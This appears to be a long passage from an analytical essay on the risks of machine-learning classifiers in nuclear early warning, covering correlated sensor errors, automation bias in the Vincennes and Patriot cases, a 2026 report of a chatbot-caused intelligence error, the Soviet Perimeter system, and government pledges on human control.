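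Gottschalk and colleagues then showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. This supports the idea behind dual phenomenology, but with a correlation of 0.25, a double alarm in the warning example would have only a 4% chance of being real.

Training networks not to share errors reduced the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but at the most extreme setting average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Errors were most strongly correlated on the images about which both networks were most confident, so high confidence from both was not independent confirmation, which matters for systems that rely on confidence scores.

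Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar, which should have less in common than five views of a digit. Their networks also misclassified between a tenth and a third of the images, and nobody knows whether false alarms that happen once in 10,000 half-hours would be correlated to the same degree. The experiments give good reason to doubt that separate classifiers are independent, but they don't provide a value of ρ for missile warning.

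People seem to make somewhat different errors from machines. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), one person's mistakes on distorted images predicted another person's better than they predicted a model's. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machine classifiers resembled each other more than they resembled people, even when they were trained on different labels or built on different pretrained networks. An analyst who looks at the raw data may therefore catch an error that a second classifier would repeat.

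### The case for fusion

Engineers have good reasons to combine sensors. If two sensors each estimate a launch site with a typical error of 10 kilometres, and their errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error to about 7 kilometres. A fusion model can also detect an object too faint for either sensor alone, and it can keep working if one of them fails.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that the sensors don't share. If every pair among n sensors has an error correlation of ρ, together they are worth

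n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sensors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides a real example. When different models estimated unknown quantities, their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

Sensor fusion can keep a system working after one sensor fails, but it can also hide the effects of a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), notes. A warning crew might keep receiving normal-looking verdicts without knowing that they now came from one sensor.

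The single score can also hide disagreement. Suppose a fusion model multiplies the odds from two classifiers, as in the earlier examples. If infrared and radar both score a track at 0.85, the fused score is 0.97. If infrared scores it at 0.99 and radar at 0.25, the fused score is also 0.97. Both sensors support the warning in the first case, while the radar data count against it in the second, but someone who sees only the fused score can't tell the two cases apart.

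### Fused verdicts in Chinese research

In an April 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Richter and Tom argue that China may be giving up this distinction. They conclude that China's plans to retaliate before an incoming attack lands probably lack a dual phenomenology requirement. China has the equipment for one, since it operates both infrared satellites and large warning radars. But they worry that later data processing could obscure which sensor made each detection, and a commander would need to know that to require two separate confirmations.

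Richter and Tom's evidence consists mainly of technical papers. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang proposed combining several sensors to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. In papers from 2017 and 2018, researchers affiliated with the Chinese military used AI-assisted models to combine measurements from several sensors into one output. Richter and Tom connect this work with other Chinese analysts' optimism about AI, and with military writings that emphasize fast reaction and contain little discussion of false alarms.

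They acknowledge that fusing data doesn't prove that the requirement is missing, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence. They would change their view if they saw evidence that fused results only advise operators, that a separate algorithm assesses each kind of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. They found little such evidence in Chinese journals and public discussion.

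The papers show that engineers in China are interested in fusion, but they are weaker evidence of its rules for using nuclear weapons. Engineers who write about recognition algorithms have little reason to describe launch procedures, and those procedures are secret. The United States is also developing fusion software while officially keeping dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom have identified a real way the safeguard could be lost, but whether China has lost it is unknown.

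### Keeping separate verdicts

A warning system can combine data from several sensors and still keep a separate result for each one. Gottschalk and colleagues list several designs for combining cameras, lidar and radar. If a single network processes the data from all the sensors, engineers can only test it as a whole. But if each sensor has its own network and software combines the results afterwards, engineers can test each network separately and measure how often their errors coincide.

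*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes a self-driving car built on this principle. It argues that combining all the sensors in one channel gives some redundancy but no independence. The alternative is separate channels, each able to drive the car safely if the other is unavailable.

In missile warning, a fused score could decide which tracks need attention and where to point a radar. The software could reserve the label "confirmed by two sensors" for tracks that the infrared and radar classifiers had each scored above, say, 0.8. A track with two scores of 0.85 would pass this test, but one with scores of 0.99 and 0.25 would not. For the second check to be useful, different teams would need to train the two classifiers on data that overlapped as little as possible, and the radar classifier should not receive the satellite's infrared result.

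However, requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of missed attacks in the opening example from 1% to about 2%. The increase would be larger for cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which neither kind of sensor detects easily. Fusion is most useful for these targets, but they are also the hardest to confirm separately with two sensors.

### When one state's alert sets off another's

The warning systems of rival states can also make correlated errors. If each system has the false alarm rate of the sensors in the opening example, a correlation of 0.1 again makes simultaneous false alarms a thousand times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

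If both states' classifiers had learned the same false rule about launches at sea, a single commercial launch could set off alarms in both states and make each suspect the other's submarines. Each government would then see its rival preparing for war just as its own sensors indicated an attack.

A false alarm in one state can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines because of a faulty chip. A rival that noticed such preparations might put its own forces on alert, and American intelligence might then report the rival's alert as a second sign of attack.

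Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, and analysts think the rival is 50 times as likely to go on alert if it is attacking as if it isn't. When they learn that the rival has gone on alert, they raise the probability of an attack to about one third. But if the rival is only reacting to bombers from the analysts' own side, it would have gone on alert whether or not it was attacking, so the probability should have stayed at 1%. This error would occur even if the infrared and radar sensors were completely independent.

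Higher readiness makes such a loop easier to start. Richter and Tom cite Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, who warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Faster detection by classifiers could also speed up the loop, especially if each side moves its forces before people have checked the first alarm.

Hayes worries that errors could spread within a state as well as between states. In the 1980s, specialists took some comfort from the loose links between America's regional commands, which they expected to dampen an error before it reached the whole system. Hayes thinks today's more centralised system could amplify a regional error within minutes, but this is his impression from reading the 2011 manual and he has not measured it. He also points out that the safety of each state's warning system depends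 on how its rivals adjust theirs, and that conflicts among other nuclear states could draw in the United States or its rivals.

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures, because they lack even a common vocabulary for discussing them. If a government knew which precautions its rival takes after an unconfirmed alarm, it would be more likely to recognise them as a reaction rather than preparations for an attack.

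## How human operators treat a machine's verdict

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers rejected false alarms that sensors or computers had produced. A state that relies on people in this way needs to know the combined error rate of the person and the machine, because crews can make a mediocre classifier fairly safe by checking its alarms well, or a very accurate one dangerous by believing every alarm.

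### Believing too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It can lead a crew to pass on a false alarm, or to assume nothing is happening because the software has given no warning. Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem. After many false alarms, people respond slowly or stop responding, and may dismiss a real one.

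A better classifier should reduce alarm fatigue but may increase automation bias. The table gives invented figures for a system that detects 99% of attacks.

| | False alarms a year | Share the crew believes | False warnings passed on | Share of real alarms the crew believes | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, tired crew | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 90% | 89% |
| New classifier, attentive crew | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 98% | 97% |
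| New classifier, trusting crew | 200 | 10% | 20 | 99% | 98% |

In the last row, the classifier cuts false alarms by 80%, but the crew passes on twice as many false warnings as before. The gain disappears once the crew is five times as likely to believe a given false alarm as it was without the classifier.

When false alarms become rarer, each alarm is more likely to be real, so it is reasonable for a crew to take it more seriously. This trust becomes a bias if the crew stops looking for evidence that a particular alarm is false. A crew that sees few false alarms also gets less practice at recognising them, and the ones that remain after filtering may be the hardest to recognise.

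Falcone and colleagues add that a warning system's long record of correctly reporting no attack may convince operators that its alarms are accurate too. They expect this effect to be stronger when software gives a verdict than when it shows radar data for a person to interpret. They think military training and trust in the organisation also contribute.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

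The Aegis tapes contradict this, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | What the ship's system recorded | What officers told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, the kind that airliners send | A code linked to Iranian military aircraft |
| Height | A steady climb to about 13,500 feet | Rapid descent |
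| Route | Inside a commercial air corridor | A turn out of the corridor to attack |

The crew, not the software, classified the airliner as an F-14, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator received a brief Mode II signal, which Iranian F-14s were known to use. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport, because the operator's equipment was still pointed there and did not follow the airliner automatically. He announced an F-14, and somebody entered that label into the system.

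An officer had a sailor check the flight schedule to rule out an airliner. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Another officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

The display made the later mistake about height easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its height in real time. Someone had to read changing numbers on a smaller screen to see whether it was climbing. The petty officer who kept reporting a descent had the correct numbers at his own station. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone under stress who is sure of what is happening misperceives whatever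 doesn't fit.

The captain's air-warfare adviser also had the numbers in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was directing a gun battle with small boats at the time and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably had not settled the decision. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought they might have been pivotal. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. This suggests that he was still undecided and that the last reports could have persuaded him to fire.

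Crowe also argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile". Standing guidance applied a similar label to every track that began in Iran, including airliners. In effect, this gave the crew a high prior for an attack before any sensor measurement. Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

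Automation bias doesn't explain this case well, since the crew would have done better to believe the machine's numbers. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators and did not discipline anyone.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. In automatic mode, it can fire without the crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software made the first mistake in both cases. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that it misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in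 on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

British investigators found several causes for the loss of the Tornado on 22 March. The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software were too wide, that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed, and that the rules of engagement were weak (Caplin, 2004). FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working.

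The UK Ministry of Defence also lists the Patriot crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation as contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its usual connection to other units, not that the computer was acting without people. The crew had a wrong label and little outside information to correct it.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew that shot down the jet had followed its procedures and believed it was firing in self-defence. Human approval offered little protection because those procedures were to act on the machine's label.

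The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and its operators as trained to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had planned for. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The shootdowns were rare relative to sorties, at one per 20,500, but they made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements.

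Hawley, an Army psychologist, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation and traces it to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and crew training never covered it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews practised routine drills and got little experience of judging ambiguous tracks.

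Hawley wrote in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating the Patriot missile system manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

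More human control would probably have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, who needed to question the machine's label. The Vincennes crew had plenty of control but used it badly, paying too little attention to the machine's data. Telling all crews to trust machines more, or less, would make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common.

Both Aegis and Patriot used rules that people had written, so neither case is evidence about how crews treat a learned classifier. Trainers could have explained Patriot's known software fault to crews, but the developers of a large neural network may not know which aircraft it will mistake for missiles.

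### The Chinese ship

A case from 2026 did involve machine learning, although the system was a language model used in intelligence work, not a sensor classifier. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

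According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a special operations analyst gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and produced the false identification. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

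The standard format seems to have made the claim look like ordinary intelligence, so readers could not easily tell that the central finding came from a chatbot. Similarly, someone who sees only a fused score can't tell which sensor produced it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began to prepare the operation, with boarding teams getting ready and military aircraft already in the air.

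Shortly before the planned boarding, officials checked the report against the underlying intelligence and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then stopped the operation. The published accounts don't name these officials or explain why they looked again, so it is unclear whether a routine check caught the error or someone happened to be suspicious.

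The evidence comes from four anonymous sources. CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the boarding preparations to two of them. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying. The account is plausible and fairly detailed, but nobody has published the report or an official inquiry.

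Several people must have handled the false report before anyone found the mistake. If five people each catch half of such errors and check independently, about 3% get through, but half get through if the last four assume the first has checked. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

The officials also had time to examine a ship's cargo records while forces prepared, whereas a missile-warning crew may have only a couple of minutes to assess an alarm. A false intelligence report could still affect nuclear warning if, before any alarm, it made leaders think an attack was more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly argues that AI in sensors and intelligence outside the launch decision may give leaders false confidence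 in what they think they know.

### Two recent cases with less evidence against AI

In late February 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. American forces were using AI to suggest targets on a large scale in that war, but the public evidence doesn't show that AI misidentified the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the strike to an outdated target database and a warning that never reached commanders. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting its label.

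In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg misidentified two American fighters over the Red Sea and fired at them. AI had no documented role in this case either. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer, who noticed friendly markings on a track that others had treated as a cruise missile. By then the ship had already hit one aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. People who have the right information can still fail to act on it or to get it to the person who is firing.

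### Experiments on advice from machines

Experiments can study trust in a machine without the confusion of combat. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to point out an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

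This effect is large, and the first result matters for filters because a crew that expects software to flag every missile may search less carefully for one the software has missed.

James Bliss and colleagues studied the opposite tendency in 1995 by giving students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If warning crews did the same with a system whose alarms were true 1% of the time, they would ignore nearly all of its alarms, including nearly all the true ones.

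Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after getting advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore make operators too trusting, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than testing the effect of training.

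These participants were students or members of the public who faced no danger. Military crews have more training, but they work under orders and time pressure, and the Patriot crews had been taught to trust their system. The experiments make both kinds of misjudgement credible, but their percentages can't be applied to a real warning crew.

### What someone like Petrov could check

Most of Petrov's reasons for doubting the Soviet alarm of 1983 didn't depend on how the software worked. An officer facing an alarm from a learned model could still count the missiles and ask whether such an attack made sense. The officer could also compare sensors, unless the software had merged their readings into one score.

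Raw data would sometimes help operators check a machine's verdict. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw output, until an upgrade made the raw data inaccessible. He suspects the algorithm is wrong, but he has less than two minutes to report and no way to test his suspicion. An infrared recording might let him see that a supposed missile wasn't climbing.

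Having operators check the raw data wouldn't help with every alarm. If a learned detector has added up faint signals from several images, an operator who looks at those images will see nothing unusual whether or not a missile is there. Operators who rarely work with raw data may also lose the skill of reading it.

Explanations are useful when they give the operator something to verify. For the invented gas flare, software could show that the high missile score came entirely from duration, and an operator would see immediately that the object had never moved. For the satellite launched from a barge, the software could show that the score depended on the launch location being at sea, and the operator could ask whether any company had announced a sea launch.

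A large neural network's score can rarely be broken down so simply. Software can highlight the part of an image that most affected the score, but it might highlight the same bright patch for a rocket and for a sunlit cloud. Explanations can also mislead people. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their results were no better than with the advice alone.

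Showing the officer the most similar tracks in the archive, and what each turned out to be, might work better. If the archive contains nothing similar, the officer knows that little evidence supports the score. Crews could also record their own assessment before seeing the software's score, so that it doesn't influence their first look at the data. This would take some of the little time they have.

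Falcone and colleagues propose relieving that time pressure with a new launch policy, "decide-under-attack", which would let a president order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved false. An operator could then report an alarm and keep checking it. The proposal depends on the cancellation getting through, and an attacker who had forged the warning might try to block it.

Armed forces can measure how well crews and software work together by mixing false alarms into exercises. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot crews train on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such exercises should run on a separate simulator, because in 1979 a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live display as a real attack. By the zero-failure bound, a crew would have to reject about 300 false alarms in a row to show that it believes no more than 1% of them. Even then,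 the crew would probably have suspected that the attacks were part of an exercise, so the result might not apply to real alerts.

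## What an automated response does with a classifier's errors

Even a careless crew has a chance to notice that an alarm is false. An automated response removes that chance, so the warning software's false alarm rate becomes the rate of mistaken attacks. The hypothetical sensor that raises one false alarm in every 10,000 half-hours would cause almost two mistaken launches a year. Requiring two such sensors to agree would make mistaken launches very rare, but only if their false alarms were almost independent.

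A trigger connected to the displays at American command posts would probably have fired three times in the seven months to June 1980, once because of a test scenario and twice because of a faulty chip. Connecting it to the raw sensor data instead would have prevented all three launches. But a Soviet trigger connected to raw satellite data might have fired in 1983, when sunlight reflected off clouds.

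### From a score to a launch

Suppose a trigger fires at any score of 0.99 or more, but only 90 of 100 alarms with such scores are real, as in the earlier example of an overconfident classifier. One response in ten is a mistake. An unfamiliar object can also score high enough to set off the trigger. If the classifier abstains, no one can review the case, so the designers must decide in advance whether "not recognised" counts as an attack.

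Automated retaliation also makes deception easier, because someone who forges a warning no longer has to persuade anyone that it is real. In 1983, Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. Engineers could program a similar check into the trigger by requiring at least 50. This would have stopped a response to the 1983 alarm, but not to the test scenario of November 1979, which showed more than 200.

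Automation bias would still matter, but earlier, because leaders have to decide whether to trust the system when they switch it on, before they have any evidence about the alarm that will trigger it.

One state's false alarm can also lead another state to retaliate. If the first state launches because of the alarm, its rival's sensors will detect a real attack, and even a perfect classifier would contribute to the retaliation by correctly identifying that attack.

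### Waiting for explosions

The Soviet Union was the only country to pursue an automated command system for launching nuclear weapons, according to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). The system was called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it reportedly worked. Once someone activated it, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

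Accounts differ on how much Perimeter would have done without people. An article in War on the Rocks describes it as a set of rockets that would radio launch orders to the missiles if other links failed. An essay reposted by Reader Supported News describes all the remaining missiles launching after the sensors detect an attack, and mentions no officer. The Council on Foreign Relations, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, reports that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s considered a version in which a computer alone would give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system the Soviet Union built semi-autonomous, which is consistent with the role of the official in the bunker.

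Perimeter may still be in use. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, described it as improved and functioning. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI, according to another article in War on the Rocks, but outsiders can't easily check this.

The table compares a trigger based on Perimeter's reported conditions with one that acts on a warning of launch. Both are assumed to work without a person making the final decision.

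| What happens | Trigger based on warning of launch | Trigger based on nuclear explosions and lost contact |
|---|---|---|
| Software mistakes sunlight or debris for missiles | Launches | Does nothing |
| Test data or a faulty chip creates a false attack | Launches if it receives the false data | Does nothing |
| Software misjudges the target or purpose of a real rocket | May launch | Does nothing |
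| A classifier misses a new type of missile | Does nothing | Launches if the missile explodes and contact is lost |
| An attacker forges a warning | Launches | Does nothing unless the attacker also forges an explosion and cuts the link |
| A terrorist group explodes a nuclear bomb in the capital | Does nothing | May launch at the wrong country |

A system that waited for explosions would not have launched in any of the historical false alarms described so far, because no explosion followed any of them. Explosions are also easier for a classifier to recognise than a nuclear missile attack, because states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests and engineers have recordings of them, while nobody has a recording of such an attack. Written thresholds may be enough to detect an explosion without machine learning. Schwartz and Horowitz note that machine learning is particularly opaque and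 could cause errors that would be less likely in a rule-based system such as Perimeter.

An explosion trigger can still make mistakes. In 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the energy of a large nuclear warhead. It caused a flash, a pressure wave and a tremor, but no radioactivity, so a system that also required radiation would not have reacted. An earthquake can also shake the seismic sensors and cut communications at the same time.

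Suppose the explosion sensors give a false signal once every ten years, and the link to the leaders fails for one hour a year. If these failures are independent, they will coincide about once in 88,000 years. If one false signal in ten has a cause that also cuts the link, they will coincide about once a century. Keeping the system off 99% of the time would make either coincidence a hundred times rarer, provided the failures are no more common when it is on. They might be more common in a crisis, since an enemy might attack the communications network.

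Perimeter could have made mistaken retaliation less likely, because leaders who trust a system to respond after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But missiles in silos may be destroyed before the system reacts, so it deters an attacker only if enough weapons and radio links would survive.

### A proposal to act on warning

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, proposed that the United States consider a more ambitious system. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving presidents too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They quoted a RAND Corporation engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

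Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance which response fits which kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They stress that, unlike Perimeter, the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

Such a system could detect missiles correctly and still respond wrongly. In March 1980, NORAD's software calculated that a missile from a Soviet exercise might land in Alaska. The proposed system might have chosen the response approved for an attack on Alaska. If the software counted one missile several times, the system could choose a response meant for a much larger attack.

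The proposal was more tentative than its title suggests. Lowther and McGiffin listed three alternatives: mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, and American weapons close enough to an adversary to put it under the same time pressure. They acknowledged that AI's failures are "numerous". They also pointed out that a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot learn nuclear war that way.

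Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, rejected both the premise and the solution. O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet* that Russia's new glide weapon gives leaders more warning time than an ordinary intercontinental missile because it is slower over a long flight. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast are a real danger to Washington, but have been for decades.

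O'Brien also thought that an automated system would lack reliable data when it needed them most, whereas a program playing Go always has an accurate picture of the board. Adversaries have a strong incentive to feed false information to sensors before a crisis, and the fighting would then damage sensors and communications. He would rather spend money on mobile command posts, refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed orders aboard submarines, and use AI only to help people make decisions.

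In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied that sceptics expect perfection from AI although people are not perfect. In his view, the United States has avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of safeguards, and AI would need layered safeguards too.

The comparison with people is fair, but it supports his case less than it seems to. Many of the safeguards that stopped past false alarms were people who compared data from different sources or asked whether an attack made sense. Software can compare sources too, though programs trained on the same archive may fail together. Writing a program to judge whether an attack makes sense is much harder.

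The proposal is also weakest against the kind of attack that motivates it, a stealthy cruise missile that arrives in six minutes. Such a missile would be faint, might be new to the classifier, and would be hard to confirm with a second kind of sensor, so a system fast enough to respond to it would have to act on very little evidence. The United States can avoid that risk and still retaliate, because its submarines at sea would survive while leaders waited to see whether anything exploded.

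### What people believe about accidents

Governments might also want automated launch to make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. He keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other AI launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

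The participants estimated several risks, including the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did neither of these things. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the British public, automation raised the average estimate by more than 13 percentage points. Automation also raised the average estimate in a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, which described the computer's control in milder terms.

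The third experiment, with 117 British members of Parliament, had a different result. According to *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the members' average estimate was 26.3% without automation and 28.2% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith that a country would test such a system before using it.

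These figures measure beliefs about accidents, not how often accidents would happen. Schwartz and Horowitz consider it debatable whether the public's fear matches reality. The politicians' answers are still a little worrying, because faith in testing could make leaders more willing to automate even if no test can measure the errors that matter.

The experiments also suggest that automation can bring a political advantage. The politicians were about nine percentage points less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated, although they didn't think he was any more likely to carry it out. Fear of accidents can make people back down, so a government might deliberately accept a higher risk of error. Patriot's software once misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and in this scenario a similar error about an aircraft near Estonia could start a nuclear war.

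### What governments have promised

Official commitments to human control cover different parts of the chain from sensor to launch.

| Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| France and the United Kingdom, long-standing policy | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| American defence act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision |
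| United States, May 2026 report | Informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons |

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 (2025) quotes both the US-Chinese statement and the French and British wording. The French and British wording is broader because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American defence act contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Schwartz and Horowitz found that Russia had made no comparable pledge.

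The UN resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The General Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it doesn't bind states. According to the UN record, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against it. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. A government that doesn't favour automatic launch may still vote against the resolution because it objects to the UN setting rules for its nuclear forces.

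The disagreement continued into December 2026. At the first conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons, its 75 member states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). Rules for conventional weapons are also unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments left open in November whether future measures on autonomous weapons would be legally binding.

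A state could keep a promise that a human will make any decision to launch and still retaliate because of a classifier's error. If software wrongly reports an attack and the president orders a launch a few minutes later, a human has made the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds events up so much that they have to rely on it.

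Lowther and McGiffin's proposal shows another gap in the November 2024 statement, which doesn't say when the human decision has to take place. A president who approves a list of responses in peacetime has, in a sense, already decided to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. A government could claim that software which later matches an attack to the list only carries out that decision. Requiring somebody to authorise each launch after the warning would close this gap, but that person could still be relying on a false warning.

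The Federation of American Scientists lists the lack of any way to verify human control as a risk, because countries may misread each other's policies. Inspectors can count missiles, but a country could break a promise to require human approval with a software update that changes nothing visible from outside.

### Whether the risk is easier to know

People who think learned systems make the risk clearer can point out that these systems are easy to test. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 tracks a month, ten years of recordings would contain 780,000 tracks. Engineers could run a new classifier on all of them and examine every track that the old and new classifiers classify differently. They could also check the new classifier's confidence scores against what each object turned out to be. American crews in 1980 had no comparable tests.

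This improvement is only partly due to machine learning. Engineers can replay an archive through written rules just as well, if they have kept and labelled the recordings. Training a classifier gives an armed force a strong reason to keep and label them.

Sceptics reply that a classifier's results on peacetime tracks are weak evidence of how it would handle a massive attack, a missile that has never flown or a forged signal. Automation strengthens this objection, because a crew may catch an occasional failure that testing missed, but with an automatic trigger a single such failure could start a war.

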